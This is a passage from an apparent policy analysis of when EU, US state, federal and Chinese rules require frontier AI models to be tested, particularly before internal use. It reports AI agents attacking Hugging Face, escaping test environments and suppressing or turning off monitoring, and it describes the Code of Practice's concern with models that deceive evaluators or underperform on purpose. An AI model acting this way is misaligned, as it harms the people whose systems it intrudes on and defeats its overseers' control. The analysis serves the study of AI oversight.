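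The duty to evaluate in Article 55 of the AI Act applies only to models with "systemic risk". These are broadly the most capable models that could cause large-scale harm, and by default they include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. According to the European Commission, their developers must assess and reduce the risks, run state-of-the-art evaluations, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against attack.

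Article 55 sets no date for the evaluations. According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, the duties for general-purpose models apply once a model is on the market. These duties took effect in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

### Notification can come before training

Article 52 creates an earlier duty that depends on computing power. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, according to *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* and the Commission's *Article 52*, which includes amendments up to July 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* gives the reason: training takes considerable planning, and developers allocate the computing power in advance.

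Suppose that on 1 October the developer of the example model commits the computing power for its training run, which will exceed 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission by 15 October, although pretraining won't finish until January.

The notification has to show that the model meets the threshold. It doesn't have to contain test results, and there may be no model to test yet. Six and a half months before the limited release, the Commission would therefore know that the example model was coming, but nothing about how it behaves. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative, but only once it finds out the model exists.

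### What the Code of Practice requires, and when

The Act leaves the details of testing largely to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), whose safety and security chapter covers models that pose systemic risk. Developers sign the Code voluntarily and can use it to show that they meet their duties under Article 55, though following it isn't conclusive proof. A developer that doesn't sign must satisfy Article 55 another way.

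Most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to the European Commission, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which governs testing.

The experts who led the drafting expected the Safety and Security chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years. Early notification would then be less useful for identifying the few models that matter most.

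The first document due is a Safety and Security Framework, in which the company describes how it will assess and reduce risks. The company must define levels of risk that would call for stronger protection and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its existing models have reached. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. For the example model, the four-week limit comes first, on 12 November. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gets an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

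During development, the company must run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" that it chooses and justifies in the framework. These evaluations can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. The company can base the trigger points on the calendar, the amount of training compute, a stage of development, wider access for users, or new tools and permissions for the model. If the results are worrying, it may have to test more thoroughly or begin a full assessment.

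The developer of the example model might choose to evaluate it at the end of pretraining in January, at the first tests with access to real systems in February, and at the start of internal use in March. It could also choose fewer points and run a short set of automated questions at each. The AI Office could challenge that choice, but the Code doesn't set a minimum number of evaluations.

The Code thus calls for cheap tests early and thorough ones late, a schedule developers would probably follow anyway to limit costs. If signatories follow it, that would therefore not show whether the Code changed their schedules or codified what they already did.

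The company must complete the full assessment before placing the model on the market. It identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds protections and repeats the process. Every signatory has to consider weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

The full assessment includes alignment evaluations because it covers loss of control, a risk the Code attributes partly to models that deceive people, seek power or resist changes to their goals. Evaluators must also use methods that reduce the chance that a model will deceive them by, for example, deliberately performing badly. These requirements are more demanding than a duty to test by a certain date. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, within limits such as a required safety margin.

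A signatory doesn't have to repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate. This should encourage early testing, because it reduces the work of testing again (r in the earlier formula) when the model has hardly changed. The benefit is probably smaller for alignment evaluations, whose results may go out of date sooner.

### Time for outside evaluators

Signatories generally have to involve independent outside evaluators in the full assessment, and must give them adequate time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This example covers evaluation teams in general, and a later passage extends it to outside evaluators.

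The 20 days cover designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests, so an evaluator may spend only part of them running tests on the model. The figure is a guide rather than a strict minimum, although a company would have trouble justifying an offer of three days. In practice, testing windows have sometimes been much shorter than 20 days.

If the limited release on 1 May counts as market placement, outside evaluators should start by about 3 April. The company may go without them if the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found no one qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search. The company would have to open that call by 6 March to finish by 3 April.

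### The model report and later changes

The AI Office must receive a Model Report from the company by the time the model reaches the market. The report includes the evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the company's reasons for going ahead. It must also describe how the company has used the model so far, including any use in developing other models. The AI Office would therefore learn about the example model's internal use, but possibly two months or more after it began.

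A company acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version without delay. For a release on 1 May, the full report would then be due by 22 May. The extension doesn't postpone the assessment itself.

The company must update the report if something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as further post-training, new tools or a serious incident. Before it supplies a deliberately changed model to the market, it must finish a new assessment and update the report. For other changes, it only has to update the report "within a reasonable amount of time". Suppose the developer of the example model lets the staff version launch training runs in August but doesn't change the public version. It may have to reassess the model, but the Code doesn't clearly require it to finish before staff get the new version. Kwon and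 Casper also point out that the company itself judges whether a change is large enough to matter, so a series of small changes might never prompt a reassessment.

For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, or if it will place a more capable one on the market within a month.

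### Duties that apply before market placement

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may proceed with developing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Samwald and colleagues define "use" to include use by the company itself. The measure therefore looks like a barrier to the example model's internal use in March, but that reading is hard to reconcile with a full assessment that isn't due until market placement. Applied strictly, the measure would also require a developer to evaluate a model before training it, which is impossible.

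A more workable reading is that the developer must make a provisional judgement before each new stage, based on forecasts, earlier models and the lighter evaluations. On this reading, a signatory would need some evidence by 1 March. The Code doesn't specify how much, so a company could comply with a check like Anthropic's 24-hour hold, and perhaps with less.

The security duties more clearly begin before a model is placed on the market. Signatories must protect a model's weights throughout its life, until they delete or publish them, and the Code lists specific measures for unreleased models. These duties address METR's concern about theft. The Code exempts models less capable than one that anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing them.

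### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers to enforce these duties. It can request information, seek access to a model for its own evaluations and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also have a model withdrawn or recalled, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

By then, the AI Office had spent a year holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. Before the August date, the European Commission said that the AI Office would prefer to check compliance by continuing these talks, possibly more intensively, and might use the formal powers where talks were not enough. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the talks have changed when developers test their models, because confidentiality rules protect much of what developers send to the AI Office.

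Even a small chance of a fine could lead a developer to test earlier. A company with a turnover of $20 billion faces a maximum fine of $600 million. In the earlier calculation, the developer would run the February tests if skipping them added more than $1 million in expected costs, and a one-in-600 chance of the maximum fine would add about that much. But the fine affects the decision only if the law requires the February tests. If internal use doesn't count as market placement, a developer that leaves its full assessment until later may not be breaking the law.

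### The case that internal use is covered

If the developer plans to release the example model in July, the Code's duties during development apply regardless of how the company uses the model before then. The dispute then mainly affects whether the full assessment is due by March or later. If the developer never intends to release the model, the dispute matters much more, because the Act might not cover the model at all. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, warns against confusing the two situations.

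The most direct argument for coverage relies on the term "putting into service", which is defined to include supplying a system for the company's own use. The Act's definition of an AI system is also not limited to products for outsiders. Pistillo argues that if the developer gives staff in a Paris office a coding assistant built on the example model, it has put a system into service in the Union.

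Most AI systems face no special requirements under the AI Act, and an internal coding assistant is unlikely to belong to a "high-risk" category such as software for hiring. The duty to evaluate under Article 55 applies to models, so it covers the model behind the assistant only if that model also counts as having been placed on the market.

Under Recital 97, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. Pistillo considers this a more persuasive basis for covering internal use than reading the word "market" broadly. Almost all serious internal use would involve a system, because staff usually need an interface to work with a model, and a model that carries out research also needs access to code, data and computing power.

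Pistillo also considers the wider reading of "market". The Act doesn't define commercial activity, but an EU regulation on products linked to deforestation includes use in a trader's own business. By analogy, supplying a model to one's own staff could count. He reports that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give use in internal processes as an example of market placement. But he has doubts about this reading because it strains the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

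The law's purpose is also an argument for reading the Act to cover general-purpose models in internal use. If the Act left them out, it could cover a company's weaker, specialised systems but miss its most capable models. Pistillo acknowledges that this gap might be deliberate, since some lawyers see the duties for general-purpose models as a lighter version of those for systems.

### The case against

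The legislators wrote "putting into service" for systems but not for general-purpose models, so a court might conclude that they left it out deliberately. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

Recital 97 is a somewhat weak basis for the opposite view, because a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. Pistillo relies on that principle when he discounts a different recital that seems to widen the exemption for research. A developer could use the same principle against him, arguing that Article 3 already defines placing on the market and that Recital 97 cannot add internal use to the definition.

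The same recital contains an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. However, the next sentence provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) limits the exception to models without systemic risk on the basis of both sentences. A frontier developer is therefore unlikely to persuade the Commission that the exception applies to it.

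Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A developer might invoke it for a model that only helps its researchers build better models. Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrower, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research.

He uses EU chemicals law to show where the exemption might end. That law defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the results, but not one that speeds up work on the company's next product.

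The analogy isn't conclusive. Pistillo also mentions that EU data protection law interprets scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of an earlier version of his analysis, accepts that the Commission might extend the exemption to very large-scale AI research. Pistillo leaves open whether the exemption covers a general-purpose model that a company puts inside a system it built only for scientific research. Because Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", a developer could argue that the model is exempt if the system is.

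Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system enters service. The European Commission describes this as work before a system or model "is released on the market", which a developer might take to include months of internal use. Apollo reads the exclusion as ending as soon as the company deploys the model, even if only to its own staff. The Act would then not cover the example model's pretraining, post-training or testing, but it would cover the work staff do with the model from March.

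Apollo concludes that the EU AI Act doesn't apply at all before deployment. This is hard to reconcile with Article 52, which can require a developer to notify the Commission before training is complete. The Act may exclude the research itself but still require the developer to report it.

### How strong the case for coverage is

Kwon and Casper, also relying on Recital 97, conclude that the rules would cover most general-purpose models in operational use inside a company. Like Pistillo, they think that using a model to speed up commercial development shouldn't qualify as scientific research. But they recognise that a model can do useful work and help its developers improve it at the same time, which makes it hard to separate development from use.

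They also observe that, for internal models, the AI Office would mainly see the high-level framework, because the detailed Model Report is due only at market placement. This fits awkwardly with their other conclusion. If Recital 97 makes internal use count as market placement, the Model Report is also due in March. If it doesn't, the duty to evaluate may not cover a purely internal model.

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. The article responds to the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which an internal OpenAI research model played a leading part.

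The Act seems more likely than not to cover a frontier model that staff use in the EU. The Commission would enforce the Act, and it already interprets the exception for internal use narrowly. But a court could disagree, particularly about how much legal weight a recital has.

The case is weaker when everyone who uses the model is outside the EU. The Act refers to own use "in the Union", and Pistillo considers it unclear how regulators will interpret the phrase. The Act also covers a foreign system if someone uses its output in the Union, so sending the model's research results to a Paris office could bring the system within the Act's scope, although that provision doesn't mention models. A US developer that kept both the model and its results in California would have a fairly good argument that its internal use was not covered.

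### Whether a limited release counts

The definition of market placement sets no minimum number of customers and includes free supply, so if the developer gives the example model to a single German bank in May for use in the bank's business, that would probably count as placement. The Code supports this reading because it treats limiting access to vetted users as a way to reduce risk, not to postpone the assessment.

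The definitions do not mention partner programmes, and some cases are less clear. If partners only look for faults and report them, the developer could argue that this is still testing under Article 2(8). If all the partners are in the United States, the model may not reach the Union market until July.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, most of which do not apply yet, allow a developer to test a system in real conditions for up to six months, in an arrangement similar to a clinical trial. The developer must submit a plan to an authority, and the plan is approved automatically if the authority does not respond within 30 days. Users must give informed consent. These provisions do not cover general-purpose models, so the May release cannot be treated as an intermediate testing stage before market placement.

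### What a developer can lawfully postpone

The date a model is placed on the market determines most of the Code's schedule. In the table, each stage of the example model begins on the first day of its month, and the dates are not adjusted for public holidays.

| Step | If internal use in the EU counts | If the limited release counts | If only the public release counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators start, with 20 business days | 1 February | 3 April | 3 June |
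| Company completes the full assessment | Before 1 March | Before 1 May | Before 1 July |
| AI Office receives the Model Report | 1 March, or 22 March with an extension | 1 May, or 22 May with an extension | 1 July, or 22 July with an extension |
| First six-month update | 1 September | 1 November | 1 January |

Before these dates, a signatory that plans a European release must notify the Commission in October, approve its framework in November, protect the model's weights and carry out lighter evaluations during development. A developer that hasn't signed the Code must also notify the Commission, but the Code's schedule of evaluations doesn't bind it.

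A US developer with no European staff or partners using the model could probably follow the July dates. Its outside evaluators could start on 3 June, three months after its own staff began to rely on the model. The Code would require it to run some lighter evaluations before then, but it could leave the most thorough alignment evaluations until June.

A developer whose Paris office starts using the model in March takes a legal risk if it waits that long. But following the March dates would be difficult, because outside evaluators would have to start on 1 February, just after pretraining, and spend their 20 days on a model that post-training was still changing. The developer would need to either delay internal use by several weeks or have the evaluators repeat some tests on the version staff would use.

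If the developer uses the model only outside the EU and never releases it there, it may have no duties under the Act. Even the duty to notify might not apply, because the Act defines the provider of a general-purpose model as a company that places it on the market. But few developers can be sure in October that they will never want to sell a model in Europe, and one that did not notify and later decided to sell there might have missed the deadline.

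## Rules in the United States and China

If a US developer keeps a model out of Europe, American rules largely determine whether any government learns about the model before release. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. The three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

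### California: a report at release and summaries of internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward that total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by moving computing power from pretraining to later stages. The strictest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. We assume the developer of the example model meets this definition.

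SB 53 sets separate deadlines for releasing a model and for using one internally. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The report is due by 1 May if the partners who receive the example model in May use it for their own work, and by 1 July if they mainly look for faults.

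The second clock covers internal use. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. SB 53 doesn't define a reasonable schedule, and the developer only has to inform the office in writing of the one it chooses. With summaries at the end of each quarter, the first to cover the example model's internal use would arrive on 31 March, 30 days after staff began to rely on it. With summaries every six months, the office might receive none covering that use until 30 June, two months after partners got the model.

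Read literally, "any assessment" requires the developer to summarise the assessments it makes, but not to make a new one each quarter. The duty to assess comes from a different part of the law, which requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. It must also cover the security of unreleased weights.

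SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Alignment evaluations can test for evasion of control, but SB 53 doesn't specify which tests a developer must run or what score a model must reach. The developer decides both in its framework.

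### What the developer decides for itself

SB 53 requires the framework to address how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it "extensively" internally. The law doesn't define "extensively", and Kwon and Casper point out that it could refer to how long staff have used the model, how much they use it, how many other systems it connects to or how far they rely on its output. The developer of the example model could reasonably argue that 50 engineers trying it in March is not extensive use. That argument would be much weaker in April if the model were writing most of the company's code.

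The developer also sets the criteria for when a model has been "substantially modified" and needs a new transparency report. The July version of the example model has the same weights as the May version but different safeguards, so whether it needs a second report may depend on the company's criteria. As under the EU's code, a series of small changes made inside the company might never count as a substantial modification.

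Regulators would have trouble checking any of this, because they receive summaries rather than the underlying test data. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) says that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but Kwon and Casper also find that the law provides no independent verification. SB 53 does prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also protects some employees who report concerns.

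The state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their published promises, but also a reason to promise less. A developer can be fined for skipping alignment evaluations before internal use only if it had committed to running them.

Late amendments weakened the law considerably. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept assessments of internal models out of public view, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The example developer would run its February tests only if it expected skipping them to cost more than $1 million. A single $1 million penalty wouldn't be enough, even if the developer were certain to pay it. The original $10 million penalty would have been enough at any chance of paying above 10%, provided the developer had promised the tests in its framework.

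### The first year of SB 53

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, over roughly two and a half days. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state did not consider the attack serious enough to require reporting under SB 53.

Under the definition of a "critical safety incident," theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, which falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Assembly analysis shows that legislators had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause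 harm. Aircraft makers, by contrast, have to report certain dangerous failures even when the aircraft lands safely.

A fourth category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI reported in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). That sounds closer to the fourth category, but whether it qualifies would depend on whether the agents used deception and how much danger this revealed. Outsiders can't easily find out whether a company has filed a report, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

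OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed it.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 authors, reviews the year since SB 53 passed. In that time, models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases, so risks that had been hypothetical are now documented. The report defends the law as a critical first step whose main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. It recommends that California expand its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates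 AI research. It also describes some basic questions as unsettled, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. One author now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, so the group has close ties to both the regulator and the industry.

It is hard to tell whether SB 53 has made any developer test earlier. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and a system card can serve as the transparency report. For a company that already published both a framework and system cards, the deadline tied to release probably changed the paperwork more than the testing. The summaries of internal use are more likely to have changed behaviour, since companies had less reason to produce them before. But they are confidential, so researchers can't compare their dates with the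 dates of internal use. The office's first annual report on incidents is due by January 2027 and will contain only anonymised, combined information.

### New York: similar duties and a register of developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad duties without enough detail. She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

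The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same computing power and revenue thresholds as SB 53, and the same two timing rules. It does not define "extensively".

New York gives its regulator more control than California does over how often developers report on internal use. A developer can replace the quarterly summaries with another schedule only if an office in the Department of Financial Services agrees. The office could therefore refuse a plan to report on the example model's internal use every six months. California's law doesn't explicitly give its office that power.

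The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is also harder to postpone. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't gain time by holding a long internal investigation. But the definition of an incident is the same as California's, so a repeat of the Hugging Face attack might not be reportable in New York either.

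The biggest addition is a register, which has no equivalent in California. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement. Because this covers development, the duty can apply before a training run starts. But the statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company has to renew it only every two years or when something important changes. The law doesn't require a description of any model or test. Kwon and Casper think the register helps the state find the companies it regulates but leaves it unaware of what they are running internally.

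A developer that fails to file can be charged $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. For more serious breaches, such as not following its own framework, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. With the example's $1 million threshold, the risk of a $3 million penalty would justify the February tests if the developer saw more than a one-in-three chance of paying it.

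New York's office can write rules to implement the Act and can consider additional reporting requirements. It could presumably use this power to define "extensively". If the definition were based on how many employees use a model, or on what permissions they have given it, the developer would know more precisely when its review was due.

The Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Suppose the example model's developer has offices only in California and gets its first New York customer in July. The developer could argue that New York's rules did not cover the model in March, which would remove most of the benefit of the stricter schedule. A large company with engineers in New York would find that argument much harder to make.

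### Federal access before release

Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can choose to give the federal government access to new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order does not create a power to license models.

The draft reportedly allowed 90 days. For the example model's limited release on 1 May, that would have let the government start on 31 January, a month before staff began using the model. Under the final order, it can start on 1 April, a month after staff began using it. With the earlier start, government testers would have had to spend February on a model that was still in post-training, but they would have had a chance to raise concerns before internal use, which the final order doesn't give them.

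Thirty days include about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU's code of practice suggests for evaluators. That is a useful amount of time if the developer provides full access from the first day. However, the period counts back from a planned release date, so it has no start date for a model that a company uses only internally.

The government also held back two models in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A hold on release gives testers more time with the version that is about to ship. Unless it also restricts the developer's own staff, it lengthens the time they use the model before release. Delaying the example model's release from May to June would extend that time from two months to three. The White House accord of September 2026 also covers internal controls, which can limit what a model can do from its first day of internal use.

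The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would create firmer duties. Developers would have to join a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and model weights if the Department of Energy asked. The evaluations would cover scheming and loss of control as well as dangerous capabilities. The bill would bar developers that refused from giving outsiders access to their AI systems.

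Kwon and Casper think the duty to cooperate arguably covers a model that the company never releases and only uses to automate its own research, if this counts as use in interstate or foreign commerce. The department could then request the example model's weights in January and test them before March. But it would first have to know that the model existed. A company could run a powerful internal model for years without the department finding out, unless an employee spoke up or the company released it.

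Combining the bill with a register like New York's would solve only part of this problem, because the department would know which companies to ask but not when they had a new model. It would know when to ask if companies also had to notify the government of large training runs, as they do in the EU.

Anthropic's policy framework, from June 2026, is modeled on aviation. How early such a scheme applied would depend on which part of aviation law it copied. Legislators could create an expert agency with inspectors and still require its approval only at release, in May. If they also copied the rule on first flights, developers would need their first permission in February.

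### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and the company's wider testing practices. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws on its title page. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, which Bonta's office describes as interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people.

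Neither law requires a product to have been sold or released, so the state can use them against harm done during testing. The complaint alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately leaves them out or removes them during training and experiments. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped from the test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it.

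The court still has to decide whether the laws apply to these facts, and the state's two main arguments have different weaknesses. One argument is that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it ran its experiments under strict control. If the state can prove that the assurances were false, the argument fits easily within a law against fraudulent business practices. But it would be of little use against a developer that ran the same tests and never described its precautions.

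The nuisance argument requires the state to show that the testing endangers the public at large and not just one company. It doesn't depend on what OpenAI told anyone. As evidence, the state points to other intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including into databases of widely used code and foreign government databases of health information. OpenAI could reply that the damage was limited. It has said that the July incident did not affect customer data or the availability of its services. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

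The fines might be small. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the state has sued two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the fines would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), but a different way of counting could produce a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, and it wants a court order to change the practices. The order could matter far more than the fines because it could impose conditions on future tests, whether or not OpenAI planned to release the models.

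The case also shows why liability is an unreliable incentive to test early. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports the allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. In Shavell's model, a company takes too little care if victims are unlikely to sue, and victims can't sue over incidents they never hear about. This suit followed an attack on another technology company, which noticed the intruders and traced them.

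If the state wins, developers will have a stronger reason to secure their test environments and check how a model behaves before giving it dangerous tools. That could move some of the example model's alignment evaluations forward to February. But the general laws set no date for these evaluations and no standard for passing them, so each developer would have to guess what a court would later find adequate.

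### China: offering a service to the public

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Article 2 applies them to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms.

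The exclusion covers internal use, whose status is still unsettled in the EU. If the example model's developer were Chinese, its staff could use the model from March without coming under the Measures, however capable it was. The limited release to a few businesses in May might also fall outside the Measures, because those businesses are not the public in the ordinary sense. The duties would begin when the public service launched in July. Other Chinese laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data, could apply earlier.

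That makes the Measures close to a pure release trigger. Chinese developers would therefore be a good group for checking the earlier predictions about when developers run tests, if researchers could separate the law's effect from that of commercial pressure.

### The dates for the example model

The table assumes that New York's law is in force, that the developer works partly in New York and meets both states' thresholds, and that each stage begins on the first day of its month. The federal bill appears as if Congress had passed it.

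| Rule | What starts the duty | What is due | Date for the example model | Covers a model that is never released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's register | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | A statement identifying the company | Before training | Yes |
| California and New York, internal use | The calendar | A confidential summary of any risk assessments | 31 March and every quarter, unless another schedule applies | Yes |
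| California and New York, review of assessments | A decision to release the model or use it "extensively" inside the company | A review under the company's own framework | March or later for internal use, by 1 May for release | Yes, if the use is extensive |
| California and New York, transparency report | Access for third parties, except mainly to develop or evaluate the model | A public report with summaries of risk assessments | 1 May, or 1 July if partners only evaluate it | No |
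| California and New York, incidents | A critical safety incident | A report within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York | Whenever one occurs | Yes |
| June 2026 executive order | A planned release to trusted partners | Voluntary access for the government | From 1 April | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, evaluation | A federal request | Code, training data and weights | Any time after the request | Arguably |
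| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, ban on deployment | Access for anyone outside the company | Compliance with the evaluation programme | By 1 May | No |
| Laws behind California's suit | An unfair, unlawful or fraudulent practice, or a public nuisance | Whatever a court orders | Any time, including tests in February | Yes |
| China's Interim Measures | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | A security assessment and algorithm filing for some services | 1 July | No |

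Under the two state laws, a developer that uses the model only internally and has promised no particular tests in its framework could let staff start working with the model on 1 March after a brief check. It could run its main alignment evaluations later, because neither state sets a deadline for finishing them.

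## How long AI models are tested before release

Of the rules described so far, only the EU's Code of Practice suggests how long outside evaluators should have with a model, and it gives 20 business days as an example rather than a minimum. Developers' system cards and evaluators' reports show how long evaluators have actually had with models before release, a period called the testing window.

### Testing windows on record

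Michael Chen collected public figures on testing times in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. He drafted it with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, then spot-checked and corrected it, and he advises readers to check the original sources. His dates for GPT-5 match METR's account of its access, and his entry for the British government's testing of Opus 4.6 matches Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Most of his other figures rest on the passages he quotes. METR (2026) reported ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and the same for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

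The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies, and SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation. The table's fourth column shows calendar periods converted to approximate business days.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Stated window | Business days | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 | Chen |
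| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | Chen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 | Chen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 | Chen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | Chen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Under 5 | Chen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 | Chen |
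| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week | 6; 5 | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week | 3; 5 | Anthropic; Chen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | Chen |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 | METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 | METR |

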